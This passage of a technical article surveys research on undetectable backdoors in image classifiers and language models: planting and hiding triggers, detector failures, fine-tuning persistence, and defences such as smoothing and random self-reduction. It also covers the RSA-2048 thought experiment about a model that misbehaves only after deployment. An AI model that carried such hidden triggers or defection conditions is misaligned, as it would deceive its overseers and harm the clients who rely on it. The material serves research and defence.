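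The formal definition requires only that the code can be recovered from the altered prompt. The prompt doesn't have to look natural or keep its meaning, so a function that overwrites the end of the prompt with the code would qualify. The theorem proves that the branch is hidden in the model, but it doesn't guarantee that someone reading the prompts would fail to notice the altered ones.

The language-model version also leaves out the signature. In a loan application, the trainer can sign the leading digits and put the signature in the trailing ones, but text has no obvious division like this. Without a signature, anyone who decodes the seed from one triggered prompt can hide it in others. Kalavasis and colleagues leave non-replicable backdoors in language models to future work.

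### The obfuscated baseline and its cost

Bogdanov and colleagues object that even the honest models in this construction must contain obfuscated circuits, which makes them more contrived than those in their own construction. For a language model, the padding would have to be large enough to hold a second language model. A bank that received an ordinary network from one supplier and an obfuscated circuit from another could easily tell them apart.

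Kalavasis and colleagues argue that suppliers have good reasons to obfuscate. Readable weights may expose a company's methods, and attackers can sometimes extract training data from them. They cite as a precedent Microsoft's distribution of Office as machine code without the source. But machine code is only a heuristic form of obfuscation, and the theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem is perhaps most useful as a warning to clients, since a bank that accepts a model obfuscated with iO can't expect to detect a backdoor by inspecting it.

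No supplier could deliver such a model today. Bogdanov and colleagues call the known methods "concretely inefficient", and Choudhary and colleagues also consider them impractical. The definition guarantees only that the obfuscator's running time is polynomial in the size of the circuit, and that time can still be enormous. The image classifier ResNet-18 performs at least hundreds of millions of multiplications per picture, and multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes roughly a thousand gates, so the circuit would have hundreds of billions of gates before obfuscation. If obfuscation only squared that number, the obfuscated circuit would have more than 10^22 gates.

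Kalavasis and colleagues ask whether weaker tools than iO could produce a white-box undetectable backdoor. Choudhary and colleagues have since given a partial answer for pre-trained image classifiers. They add a faint pattern along a secret sparse direction to some of the weights, then add random noise to hide it. Distinguishing the backdoored classifier from the same classifier with only the noise added is as hard as sparse PCA. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked on more than 93 per cent of pictures. However, the trigger is the same pattern for every picture, so it is replicable, unlike the trigger in the obfuscated classifier.

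### Models that know only their training data

Obfuscation can also hide a much cruder fault. In one of Moitra and colleagues' examples, a drug company publishes the data from a large trial together with a model that recommends treatments. The model fits every patient in the trial, but the company has designed it to fail on others. Doctors can't easily run a second trial, so they have to judge the model from its code and the published data.

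Moitra and colleagues call this "spoofing". In the strong version, a learning algorithm produces a model that makes no mistakes on the training data. The model is equally likely to be right on all valid inputs or on only half of them, which is no better than guessing. No efficient algorithm given the training data and the model's code can distinguish the two cases with accuracy above 2/3. They prove that this is possible if iO exists along with a unique signature scheme, in which every message has exactly one valid signature.

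The task in the proof is trivial, since the right answer for every valid input is 1. Each input contains a random string, a verification key and signatures on many short fingerprints of the string. Anyone can check that an input is valid, but nobody without the signing key can produce a new one. This models a setting where doctors can recognise a genuine patient record but can't generate new ones.

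The good model and the bad one disagree on half of all inputs, so iO alone doesn't make them indistinguishable. The proof connects them by a series of small changes, each of which makes the model reject every input containing one particular signature that doesn't occur in the training data. If a tester could notice one of these changes, a forger could use her to recover that signature. He would write a program that makes the change only if, say, the signature's fifth bit is 0. He can write it without knowing the signature, because every input affected by the change contains the signature, and the program can read the bit from there. The program behaves exactly like the model either before or after the change, and iO makes it indistinguishable from that model, so the tester's response reveals the bit. Repeating this for every bit would give him a forged signature, which a secure scheme rules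 out.

After the last step, both models answer only on the training data, where they agree, so iO applies. The short fingerprints keep the number of steps manageable. With 1,000 training examples, they have 12 bits, so each kind of fingerprint has only 4,096 possible values. Each fingerprint of a new input matches one from the training data with probability at most 1/4, but the input has so many fingerprints that at least one is almost certainly new.

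Spoofing is easy to detect with fresh data, so it is a threat only where new examples are very hard to get. A model that is right half the time has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting all 20 new patients right. Kalavasis and colleagues stress that a backdoor is different, because it affects such a tiny share of inputs that the model generalises as well as the original.

Moitra and colleagues also prove a weaker result without cryptographic assumptions, in which the trainer has more computing time than the tester. The correct answers come from a long string that the trainer can compute but that looks random to anyone with less time. The bad model scrambles every position in the string that the training data don't cover, and a slower tester can't detect the change. However, the theorem guarantees only that each such tester fails for infinitely many input sizes, so she might still succeed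 at the size a particular client uses.

Some researchers try to bound a network's error on new data with a formula based on its weights. The strong result implies that, under its assumptions, no efficiently computable formula can always distinguish networks that generalize well from those that don't. A formula could still work for ordinarily trained networks without obfuscated circuits.

### Storing a fingerprint of the trigger

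The seed check would protect the seed even without an obfuscator. An inspector could then read r in the model and see that something was being compared with it, but still couldn't work out the seed. *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns et al., 2024) uses a similar principle. The weights store a one-way image of the trigger, such as its hash, instead of the trigger itself. The model applies the same one-way function to each prompt and changes its behaviour if the result matches.

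Hashing the trigger defeats attempts to find it by search. According to Choudhary and colleagues, detectors typically reconstruct a candidate trigger and test whether it is unusually effective. Such a search usually improves the candidate step by step, which works only if a candidate close to the real trigger produces some of the effect. But a prompt with one wrong letter has an unrelated hash, so the model treats it like any other prompt.

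*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes these backdoors as "unelicitable" by any efficient adversary, even one with white-box access, but not as fully white-box undetectable. An inspector who recognises the comparison in the weights can disable it. The inspector may also be able to force a match and see what the model does without learning the trigger. The trainer could prevent this only by making the hidden behaviour depend on the trigger, for example by encrypting it with the trigger as the key.

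The trigger also has to be hard to guess. If it is a famous quotation or a common phrase, an inspector who has found the stored hash can compare it with the hashes of a billion candidates in less than an hour on an ordinary computer. Ten words drawn at random from a list of 8,192 give 130 bits, which makes a search infeasible, but they would look strange in a prompt. And since the trigger is a password rather than a signature, anyone who finds it in the operator's logs can check it against the stored hash and reuse it in their own prompts.

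## Where the cryptographic guarantee stops applying to real models

A proof that no efficient tester can find a backdoor applies to a particular model only if the model meets the proof's assumptions. In 2026 three groups built versions of the 2022 white-box backdoors and measured how they behaved at ordinary sizes. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) programmed the cosine-feature construction itself. Choudhary and colleagues adapted the ReLU construction to modern image classifiers, as did *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*. A real client's position turns out to differ in several ways from that of the tester in the proofs.

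### Models of a fixed size

The theorems describe what happens as a security parameter grows. For Choudhary and colleagues, this parameter is the width of the network's final layers. Their theorem doesn't specify how fast a tester's advantage shrinks as the width increases, because the planted clique conjecture it relies on doesn't specify a rate either. They add that the advantage cannot be negligible in the cryptographic sense, because subexponential algorithms for sparse PCA already exist.

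The image classifier ResNet-18 passes 512 features to its final layers. At that width, the secret direction has about √512, or 22, non-zero coordinates, which can be placed in about 2 × 10^38 ways. That is too many to try, but the theorem doesn't establish how long the best algorithm would take.

In these experiments, a client could often have spotted the backdoor by measuring accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the clean ResNet-18 models labelled 86.8 per cent of test pictures correctly, as did the reference models, to which Choudhary and colleagues had added only the masking noise. The backdoored models averaged 78.3 per cent. The standard deviations over ten runs were 0.6 points for the clean models and 4.3 for the backdoored ones. If the accuracies are normally distributed, a client who rejected every model below 85.3 per cent would catch about 95 per cent of the backdoored models and wrongly reject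 about 1 per cent of the clean ones, an advantage of about 0.94. She would need to know what accuracy to expect, but she could learn that from other people's results with the same network and data.

The theorem rules out such a gap only in the limit. The backdoor is supposed to stay inactive on ordinary pictures because their features hardly point along the secret direction. The group estimates that a typical picture's component along that direction is about √(k/d) of its length, where d is the width and k is the number of non-zero coordinates. With k = √d, this is d^(−1/4), or 0.21 for a width of 512. Reducing it to 0.01 would take a width of 100 million. The Vision Transformer, another common type of image classifier, lost far less accuracy (0.2 points on CIFAR-10), so an accuracy check would be much less effective there.

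Choudhary and colleagues tested three published detectors. Neural Cleanse looks for a class that the model will assign to any picture after an unusually small change. FeatureRE runs a similar search on the network's internal features, and UNICORN combines the two approaches. The average advantage was 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN. In most settings, FeatureRE flagged either every model or none.

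These averages come from only ten backdoored and ten reference models per setting, and the group took the absolute value of each difference. Under this procedure, a useless detector that flags 30 per cent of models at random would still show an average advantage of about 0.16. The experiment can't distinguish a useless detector from a slightly useful one, but it does show that none of the three detectors is reliable.

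The theorem's condition on the strength of the backdoor is also slightly too loose at the paper's sparsity, k = √d. Let t be the number of altered columns of weights and θ the ratio of the planted variance to the noise variance. The theorem allows any θ that grows more slowly than k√(log d / t). A tester who knows the original weights can subtract them and sum the squared differences. The backdoor shifts this sum by about θ√(t/2d) standard deviations. When k = √d, the condition allows values of θ for which the shift grows without limit, though very slowly, so the tester can detect the backdoor. Making k a slightly smaller power of d fixes this.

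Collins and colleagues implemented the cosine-feature attack using only NumPy and SciPy, two standard Python libraries. They generated the layered vectors in two ways. One method draws vectors from a normal distribution and discards those that fall between the layers, which is most of them. The other picks a layer at random and then a point near it. They varied the share of input coordinates that carried the key and ran statistical tests on the models' weights and answers. They found no evidence of a difference from clean models.

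The group did not reproduce the argument that links detection to lattice problems, and general-purpose statistical tests can't replace it. With a key of only two coordinates, the hardness theorem's scale is 2√2, so the vectors lie in stripes about 0.35 apart, which anyone who plotted them would see. Yet the vectors' variance equals 1 in every direction to more than 60 decimal places, and each coordinate on its own follows a bell curve unless the stripes line up with an axis. The tampered layer would pass many standard tests, so passing them is little evidence that a key of 50 or 100 coordinates is long enough.

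Designers of lattice-based encryption deal with this problem by estimating how long the best known attacks would take at each key size. The smallest version of ML-KEM, the American standard for encryption that resists quantum computers, uses a secret of 512 numbers. A trainer who wanted to rely on the 2022 backdoor would need a similar estimate for her key length.

### Weights that no formula describes

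In a cosine-feature model, the training method specifies the distribution from which an honest trainer draws the first layer's parameters, so Goldwasser and colleagues can write it down. Nobody can write down the corresponding distribution for a network whose weights have all been fitted to data.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* cites experiments in which most directions in trained weights looked like noise and a few stood out, about one for each class the network had learned. Under the Marchenko–Pastur law, the variation along each direction in a square matrix of pure noise should fall between almost zero and four times the variance of a single weight. In a trained network, a direction above that range may be a planted backdoor or something the network learned, so a tester can't treat it as proof of tampering. An attacker also can't use the law to prove that her backdoor is hidden.

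The group's attack exploits this ambiguity. They insert an extra layer before the output, train the network normally, and find a direction in that layer that separates two classes, such as ships and trucks. They keep the largest tenth of the direction's coordinates and stretch the layer's weights along the resulting direction. Then they merge the extra layer into the output layer, which restores the original architecture. Finally, they search for a faint pattern that moves pictures of ships in the chosen direction when added to them.

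They conjecture, but do not prove, that for some settings no practical test would detect this. Their only rule for choosing those settings is to keep the stretch small. Their secret direction is not random, unlike the one in the 2022 proof, and they concede that a strong tester could estimate it.

The variance of 0.1 that they added along the chosen direction may not be small either. A square layer of 512 units that starts from the default weights in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, has a variance of about 0.00065 per weight. If training left this roughly unchanged, the attack would multiply the variance in one direction by about 150. The client sees only the product of this layer and the output layer, so the increase may be harder to notice than it would be in the layer itself.

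Choudhary and colleagues retain a proof by using the classifier with masking noise but no backdoor as their clean reference. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* argues that, with the noise added, this reference is no longer a naturally occurring model. It also notes that the proof assumes ReLU activations, while many newer networks use smoother ones.

The reference only has to be harmless, which answers the first objection. If it gives the same answers as the original, any sound detector must accept it, and a detector that accepts it can't catch the backdoored model. This shows that no efficient detector can be right about every conceivable model, but a hosting platform can tolerate some mistakes. If honest suppliers rarely add such noise, the platform could reject all noisy weights and inconvenience almost nobody. Similarly, a client could avoid the problem described by the theorem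 of Kalavasis and colleagues by refusing obfuscated networks.

The noisy model also doesn't always give the same answers as the original. In the experiments, the two agreed on between 97.17 and 99.97 per cent of pictures, depending on the network and data. The supporting lemma covers only inputs that the original classifies with a comfortable margin, and the margin assumption concerns natural pictures, not pictures with a trigger. However, Choudhary and colleagues tested the trigger directly and found that it succeeded about as often on the noisy models as on the originals, which is good evidence that the noise had not created a backdoor of its own.

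The claim that a detector's advantage against the noisy reference carries over to the original model is too broad. It holds for detectors that see only the model's outputs, but not necessarily for detectors that inspect its weights, because two networks can agree on nearly every image and still have weights that are easy to tell apart.

### Testers with a clean copy

The tester in the formal definition can run the honest training procedure herself, because it is efficient, and compare the suspect model with as many honestly trained models as she likes. But she doesn't get a clean version of the suspect model from the same training run.

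*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* assumes a weaker tester, who can't train any clean models because she lacks the computing power, expertise or full training data. This assumption fits a bank that outsourced its training for those reasons, but not a company that downloads a modified version of a well-known public model, since that company can usually download the original too.

A client with a copy of the original model could detect several of the backdoors by comparing the two models. If the backdoor uses a signature verifier, the comparison would expose the added circuit. The latent-space attack changes only the output layer, so the client could find the change by subtracting the original weights and undo it by restoring that layer.

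With the backdoor of Choudhary and colleagues, subtracting the original weights from the altered ones leaves columns of what looks like random noise. Their proof allows the tester to know the original weights, and under its assumptions the tester still can't tell whether the noise hides a pattern. But the client doesn't need to know whether it does, because she can see that somebody altered those columns without an obvious reason and can use the original model instead.

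A supplier who trains a model from scratch can prevent anyone from comparing it with a clean version by adding the backdoor before releasing the weights. With the cosine-feature backdoor, even the supplier has no clean version, because the tampering is in the random numbers that training starts from. An honest run would start from different numbers and produce different output weights, so comparing the two models would not reveal the backdoor.

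### Further training

Clients often fine-tune a model, which means they continue training it on their own data. The persistence theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues covers networks whose weights receive no gradient, so it does not cover backdoors mixed into working weights. Choudhary and colleagues tested their backdoor on CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (traffic signs) by fine-tuning the final layers for 20 passes over 390 to 730 clean images.

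| Pictures | Network | Accuracy lost to the backdoor (points) | Trigger success before (%) | After fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional network | 6.1 | 99.5 | over 99 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 8.5 | 93.5 | 40.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision Transformer | 0.2 | 99.6 | over 99 |
| SVHN | Small convolutional network | 5.9 | 75.5 | 71.1 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 9.1 | 80.4 | 3.1 |
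| SVHN | Vision Transformer | 1.4 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| GTSRB | Small convolutional network | 7.9 | 75.0 | 4.9 |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 7.0 | 60.8 | 21.9 |
| GTSRB | Vision Transformer | 0.4 | 70.8 | 56.2 |

The group concludes that fine-tuning is an unreliable defence. The table also shows that fine-tuning removed more than half of the trigger's success in the four cases where the backdoor had lowered the model's accuracy by at least 7 points, but about two thirds or more of it remained in the other five.

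One would expect this from gradient descent. Training on clean pictures tends to weaken a backdoor that disturbs the model's answers on them, but it mostly leaves alone a backdoor that doesn't, as it does a signature verifier that always outputs "reject". Nine cases are few, and the type of network could explain part of the pattern, since all three ResNet-18 models are in the first group. Still, the pattern suggests that better hidden backdoors also last longer.

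Fine-tuning also restores most of the lost accuracy that might have revealed the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, a single pass raised the small network's accuracy from 74.1 to 79.1 per cent, close to the clean model's 80.2, while the trigger still worked almost every time. A client who measured accuracy only after fine-tuning would see nothing wrong.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* tried cruder changes, such as deleting units, capping large weights and adding noise to all weights, and stopped each before accuracy fell by more than 5 per cent. It reports that the trigger kept a high success rate throughout, though in some cases that depends on what counts as high. One trigger made a ResNet-18 classify immune cells as tissue debris in 88 per cent of images, and capping the weights cut this to 35 per cent. The same trigger succeeded 27 per cent of the time on a network that had never had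 a backdoor, so capping removed nearly all of what the backdoor had added.

### When anyone can fool the model

The clean network's 27 per cent points to a more basic difficulty. An ordinary image classifier has so many adversarial examples that a pattern made for a backdoored model often works on a clean one too. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* measured this for 16 pairs of classes. On average, the triggers succeeded on 93 per cent of pictures when the model had the backdoor and 53 per cent when it did not, but the results varied enormously between pairs.

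| Network | Intended mistake | Clean model (%) | Backdoored model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer | One type of white blood cell for another (basophil for eosinophil) | 0 | 89 |
| ResNet-18 | Ship for truck | 33 | 93 |
| ResNet-18 | Deer for horse | 64 | 90 |
| Vision Transformer | Car for truck | 91 | 95 |
| Vision Transformer | Fat tissue for background | 96 | 100 |

In the blood-cell case the attacker gains almost everything from the backdoor. In the last two cases she risks exposure for four percentage points.

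Even these comparisons overstate how much the backdoor helps an attacker, because the group optimised each trigger against the backdoored model and then tried it on the clean one. An outsider attacking a clean model would optimise against that model directly and should do better than the results in the middle column.

Choudhary and colleagues' triggers worked less often on clean models, less than 3 per cent of the time in six of the nine settings and 29 per cent at most. But the group had designed them to move the features in a random secret direction, not to fool a clean classifier. The triggers could change each pixel value by up to 24 on the 0-to-255 scale, whereas someone who has the weights of an undefended classifier can usually make it misclassify a picture with changes of 8 or less, chosen separately for each picture.

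Goldwasser and colleagues did not compare the key holder with such an outsider. Bogdanov and colleagues report that the outsider does better than the key holder against the cosine-feature backdoor.

A key can still be useful because its holder can add one prepared pattern to any picture, without the weights or any computation at the time. She can also sell the pattern. If a client such as a bank keeps its model private and allows few queries, an outsider might have no practical way to search for adversarial examples. Training for robustness makes that search harder, but a backdoor might survive it. The key's advantage therefore depends on how well the client has defended the model against people without the key, which the proofs of undetectability don't measure.

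### Backdoors without a designer

People designed each of these backdoors by writing the signature verifier, choosing the striped distribution or picking the direction to stretch. There is no proof that gradient descent would produce anything similar by itself.

Gradient descent probably would not learn a signature verifier. It improves a network in small steps, and a verifier can't separate valid signatures from invalid ones until nearly every gate is in place, so the early steps towards one don't lower the loss. When an attacker teaches a network a trigger through poisoned examples, the network tends to learn something simpler, such as a few features that the triggered inputs share. Inputs that only resemble the trigger then often activate the backdoor too.

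Microsoft's scanner of February 2026 looks for learned backdoors by searching for triggers that a language model has memorised, and it benefits from the fact that approximate versions of these triggers also work. A backdoor designed to check a signature need not have either weakness, because the training data need not contain any valid signatures and a signature with one wrong bit does not activate the backdoor. A clean result from such a scanner is therefore evidence against learned backdoors but very little evidence against designed ones.

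The best-known argument that a model might misbehave behind a cryptographic lock that nobody planted is a thought experiment by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, quoted and explained in a comment under the LessWrong post *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization*. In it, developers want a model to behave acceptably on every input, so they train a second model, the adversary, to search for inputs on which the first behaves badly, and they penalise the first model whenever the adversary succeeds. If the adversary could find every such input, the first model would end up safe.

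In what Christiano called "a simple but silly example", a model behaves well unless its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that RSA Laboratories published as a challenge. The model can check claimed factors with one multiplication, but the adversary would have to factor the number to produce an input that triggers the bad behaviour, and nobody is publicly known to have done so. The adversary therefore finds no such input, and the developers never penalise the behaviour.

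The RSA-2048 model differs from Snoogle's backdoor because nobody holds the key. The supplier of a backdoored model can trigger the backdoor on the day of delivery, but the RSA-2048 model couldn't be triggered until somebody factored the number. The example comes up in The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, an interview with another safety researcher, in a discussion of how a model could detect that it is in deployment. Developers can't fake the factors, though they can fake almost any other sign that a model has left the laboratory, such as a later date or a realistic customer.

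To get around this problem, Christiano proposed that the adversary describe a class of inputs, such as "any text that contains the factors of RSA-2048", instead of producing a complete input. An overseer would then judge whether the model would behave badly on an input of that kind. The adversary would not have to factor the number, but the overseer could not run the model and look at the result. She would have to work out the model's behaviour from its internals, so the method depends on progress in understanding neural networks.

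It is unclear whether training would ever create such a model. The factors never appear during training, so a model with the lock has the same loss on the data as one without it. Weight decay would push mildly against a circuit used only for the lock. But a very capable model might implement the lock without a special circuit. It could have learned RSA-2048 from its training text, be able to check a multiplication, and infer that the factors would not appear until after training.

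Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares backdoored models to a system that reasons about its training objective and performs well by that objective unless it finds clues that it is no longer in training. The organisation calls these clues "defection triggers". Cryptography supports one part of the analogy, because if a model's behaviour did depend on a hard puzzle, no efficient search over inputs would find the trigger. The theorems don't address how likely training is to produce such a model. Experiments with planted backdoors can't measure that likelihood either, because the experimenters put the backdoors there.

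One kind of cryptographic hardness arises without a designer. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the hard-to-find pairs of inputs with nearly equal outputs also exist in honestly trained networks of the kind they study. But nobody holds a key to these networks, because an honest trainer can't find the pairs any more than her client can.

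## Removing a backdoor without finding it

A client can remove an undetectable backdoor without knowing whether it exists, for example by throwing the model away and training a new one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. They credit the analogy to Or Zamir, a co-author of the 2022 backdoor paper.

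A useful mitigation must need far fewer resources than retraining or distillation and leave a clean model about as accurate as it was. The client can keep the suspect model and, for each input, combine its answers at several other points instead of relying on its answer to the input itself. Security depends on which points the client chooses.

### Randomised smoothing

One option is to query points close to the input. Let M be the model the client received, and let ε be a vector of independent normal numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. (Here σ measures noise and no longer stands for a signature.) The smoothed model g answers

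g(x) = the class c for which Pr[M(x + ε) = c] is largest.

In practice, the client runs M on many noisy copies of x and takes the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far this answer can be trusted. Suppose there are two classes and M gives the winning answer on a share p of the noisy copies. Then g gives the same answer at every point within a distance

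R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

of x, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal number stays below with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is about 1.16.

The proof covers all models that give the winning answer on 99 per cent of the noisy copies of x. The easiest of these to fool divides the space with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. If the attacker moves the input by a distance δ towards that boundary, the winning share falls to Φ(2.33 − δ/0.5), which is 63 per cent for δ = 1, still a majority, and 47 per cent for δ = 1.2. Every other model in this group keeps at least this share, so the radius holds for any M, even one built by a malicious trainer. No larger radius can be guaranteed from p alone.

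A signature written into binary coordinates can move the input by 22.6, far outside this radius. Taking more samples would not increase the radius enough. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the client can be 99.9 per cent confident that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of only 3.8σ. A radius of 22.6 would require a σ of about 6, and noise that large would obscure coordinates that are either 0 or 1.

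The noise can still disable a backdoor that the certificate doesn't cover. If the verifier reads a coordinate as 1 when it exceeds 1/2, noise with σ = 0.5 flips each bit with 16 per cent probability. All 512 bits of a signature then stay intact in fewer than one in 10^38 noisy copies, so the smoothed answer comes from the original classifier.

But this works only against a trainer who did not expect it. One who did could copy each signature bit into 51 coordinates and have the verifier take a majority vote, which would recover the whole signature from more than 99.99 per cent of noisy copies. The trigger would then need about 26,000 coordinates instead of 512, and she could sign only features of the application that survive the noise. The smoothed model would then give her chosen answer, and the certificate of that answer's robustness would be correct.

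Smoothing is more promising for images, where an Ed25519 signature hidden in the lowest bits moves a picture by at most 0.09 (with pixel values from 0 to 1). On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers within a radius of 0.5 for 49 per cent of pictures. This fell to 37 per cent for a radius of 1 and 12 per cent for a radius of 3. Noise also lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures, from 67 per cent for the model with the smallest σ to 44 per cent for the one with the largest.

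Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, lecture notes from an MIT course, explain that the smoothed model is just M when σ = 0, and that it gives every input the same answer as σ grows without limit. Raising σ increases the radius directly but also pushes p towards 1/2, which reduces the radius, so the best σ lies somewhere between these extremes.

No useful value of σ seems to exist for the cosine-feature backdoor, because the classifier tolerates noise that moves an input by perhaps 0.1 in total. Over a million coordinates, that means a σ of 0.0001. For p = 0.99, the radius is then about 0.0002, but the backdoor key has a length of 20.

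A trainer can also corrupt a whole neighbourhood of inputs. Suppose Snoogle wants the bank to approve a particular friend. It can make the model approve the friend's application and everything near it. These are such a small share of all applications that the model's measured accuracy stays the same. Every noisy copy of the friend's application then gets the wrong answer, so smoothing returns the wrong answer too. Goldwasser and colleagues point out in the 2024 paper that smoothing assumes the model is right at most points near x, and a trainer who knows which x to target can make that assumption false.

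### The immunisation theorem

The 2022 paper has its own version of smoothing, for models that return a score between −1 and 1. The client replaces the score h(x) with an average over noisy copies, g(x) = E[h(x + ε)]. Goldwasser and colleagues make no assumptions about h, but they make two about the world. The true function f*, which the model is supposed to have learned, must have a Lipschitz bound L. The inputs must be uniformly distributed over some region of d-dimensional space. Then

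|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ) ‖x − y‖

for any two inputs x and y, and the average error of g exceeds that of h by at most 2Lσ√d.

The bound on |g(x) − g(y)| doesn't depend on either assumption. It holds because the noisy copies of two nearby inputs come from almost the same distribution. (One inequality in the printed proof omits a term, but a standard bound on the overlap of two normal distributions gives the result with a constant of 0.8 instead of e√2 ≈ 3.8.) So a client who doubts the assumptions can still smooth the model and then measure its accuracy. Only the error bound requires f* to be smooth. The proof treats the functions as zero outside the region, which pulls averages near the edge towards zero. The error bound accounts for this only if f* also fades to zero there.

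The number of queries needed to evaluate g doesn't depend on d, but it can be large. By the paper's formula, estimating g(x) to within 0.01 with 99 per cent confidence takes about 106,000 queries.

The theorem is weak when σ is large enough to matter. Noise with standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates moves an input by about σ√d. If every coordinate lies between 0 and 1, no two inputs are more than √d apart, so f* can vary by at most L√d. Once σ exceeds 1/2, the allowed extra error, 2Lσ√d, is larger than L√d, and the theorem guarantees nothing that a constant function wouldn't also achieve. At σ = 1/2, the theorem guarantees that two inputs' scores are within 1/4 of each other only if the inputs are within 0.03 of each other, or 0.16 with the sharper constant. Those distances might cover a signature in the lowest bits of a small picture, but not a change to a single binary coordinate.

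The paper's numerical example has the same difficulty. It sets L to at most d^(−3/4) and suggests thinking of the inputs as binary. With a million coordinates of ±1, such an f* can vary by at most 0.06 over the input space.

Goldwasser and colleagues warn that the method fails against a trainer who knows σ. She can choose a backdoor that changes the input by much more than σ, or use an error-correcting code so that the trigger survives the noise. If the client raises σ, she can enlarge the change again, until the client needs so much noise that the model is useless on clean inputs.

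### The faulty calculator

The alternative is to query points unrelated to the input's neighbourhood. The idea comes from work in the 1980s on correcting programs that are sometimes wrong. Suppose a calculator adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, but gets some sums wrong. A user wants 37 + 58 and worries that the calculator might get it wrong. Alam and Saalmann suggest picking a random number r and asking for (37 + r) + (58 − r) instead. With r = 30, this becomes 67 + 28, which also equals 95. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common result.

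That is enough if the errors are random, as they are in a similar example in the 2024 paper, but not if an attacker chose where to put them. The disguised questions all have the same answer, 95, and only 100 of the 10,000 possible questions have that answer. An attacker could corrupt the answers to those 100 and defeat the user every time with an error rate of 1 per cent.

The user can prevent this by disguising the two numbers independently. She picks random r and s, asks the calculator for (37 + r) + (58 + s) and for r + s, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Modulo 100, with r = 81 and s = 46, the questions are 18 + 4 and 81 + 46, the answers are 22 and 27, and the difference is 95. Each question, taken alone, is uniformly random among the 10,000 possible questions. If the calculator is wrong on 15 per cent of questions, however the attacker chose them, each round fails with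 a probability of at most 30 per cent. The majority answer over 101 rounds is wrong less than once in 3,000 times.

Computer scientists call this random self-reduction. It turns a question that an attacker may have chosen into random questions, on which an accurate program is usually right. To make the user get one sum wrong, the attacker would have to corrupt a large share of all sums, which the user would notice by testing the calculator on a few random ones.

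### A polynomial on a random line

The same trick works for polynomials. Alam and Saalmann describe the standard method for a polynomial f of total degree d over a finite field, such as the whole numbers modulo a prime. The method requires the model M to be wrong on at most a fraction 1/(3(d + 1)) of inputs.

Take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + 3x₁x₂ + 2 modulo 7. The degree is 2, so M may be wrong on one ninth of the 49 inputs, which rounds down to 5. Suppose the attacker has corrupted M's output at (2, 3), where the right answer is 4 + 18 + 2 = 24, or 3 modulo 7. The client picks a random direction, say (1, 4), and queries M at three points on the line through (2, 3) in that direction.

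| Step t | Point (2 + t, 3 + 4t) modulo 7 | Correct value of f |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 0) | 4 |
| 2 | (4, 4) | 3 |
| 3 | (5, 1) | 0 |

Along a line, f becomes a quadratic p(t), so three values determine it. The client computes p(0) = 3p(1) − 3p(2) + p(3) = 12 − 9 + 0 = 3, which is the right answer, without querying M at (2, 3).

Because the direction is random, each of the three points is a uniformly random input, so M is wrong at each with probability at most 1/9. All three answers are therefore right with probability at least 2/3, and the client can repeat the procedure with new directions and take the most common result. In general the client needs d + 1 points, which is why the permitted error rate is 1/(3(d + 1)).

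Correcting answers can take much less work than learning f again. A quadratic in 1,000 variables has 501,501 coefficients, and the client would need roughly that many labelled examples to find them. Correcting one answer still takes three queries per round.

### Answers the attacker cannot influence

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, presented at the theory conference STOC in 2025, Goldwasser and colleagues turn this idea into a definition of security. Alam and Saalmann state it with a simulator, a standard device in cryptography. Let A be the client's procedure, which can query M and draw labelled examples from the true distribution D. A is secure for D if there is a simulator Sim, with access only to D, such that for every sufficiently accurate model M:

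- for every input x, the answer of A has almost the same distribution as the answer of Sim
- A is accurate on average
- A costs much less than learning a new model from examples of D.

The simulator has no access to M, so its answers cannot depend on anything the trainer did. If A's answers are almost the same, they can't depend on what the trainer did either. The simulator only has to exist, and nobody has to run it. The definition also covers every x, including any the attacker picked because she had corrupted it.

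The definition only prevents the trainer from choosing which inputs get wrong answers. It doesn't require the answer to be correct for every x, because an honest model makes mistakes too, and the simulator may make the same ones.

The client can check that M is accurate by testing it on about 1/ε² fresh examples, where ε is the error rate, so he doesn't have to trust the supplier. He does have to assume that D belongs to a family for which A works, since the guarantee fails otherwise, and that the attacker has no control over D.

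### Why real numbers need correlated sampling

Over a finite field, such as the numbers modulo 7, a random step from any point leads to a uniformly random point. The amounts and ages in a loan application instead lie in a bounded region of ordinary space, where a random step may leave the region and the distribution of the points it reaches depends on where it started. An attacker who knows the starting point could corrupt the points the client is likely to query.

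Goldwasser and colleagues therefore have the client sample a point x uniformly from the region and take the line from his input x* through x to the edge. He then needs a second point x′ on this line that, taken by itself, is also uniformly distributed over the region. Picking x′ uniformly along the line would not achieve this. If the region is a 100-dimensional ball centred on x*, half the points picked this way would lie within half the radius, but that inner ball contains only 2^(−100) of the volume. An attacker could corrupt all of the inner ball without any measurable loss of accuracy.

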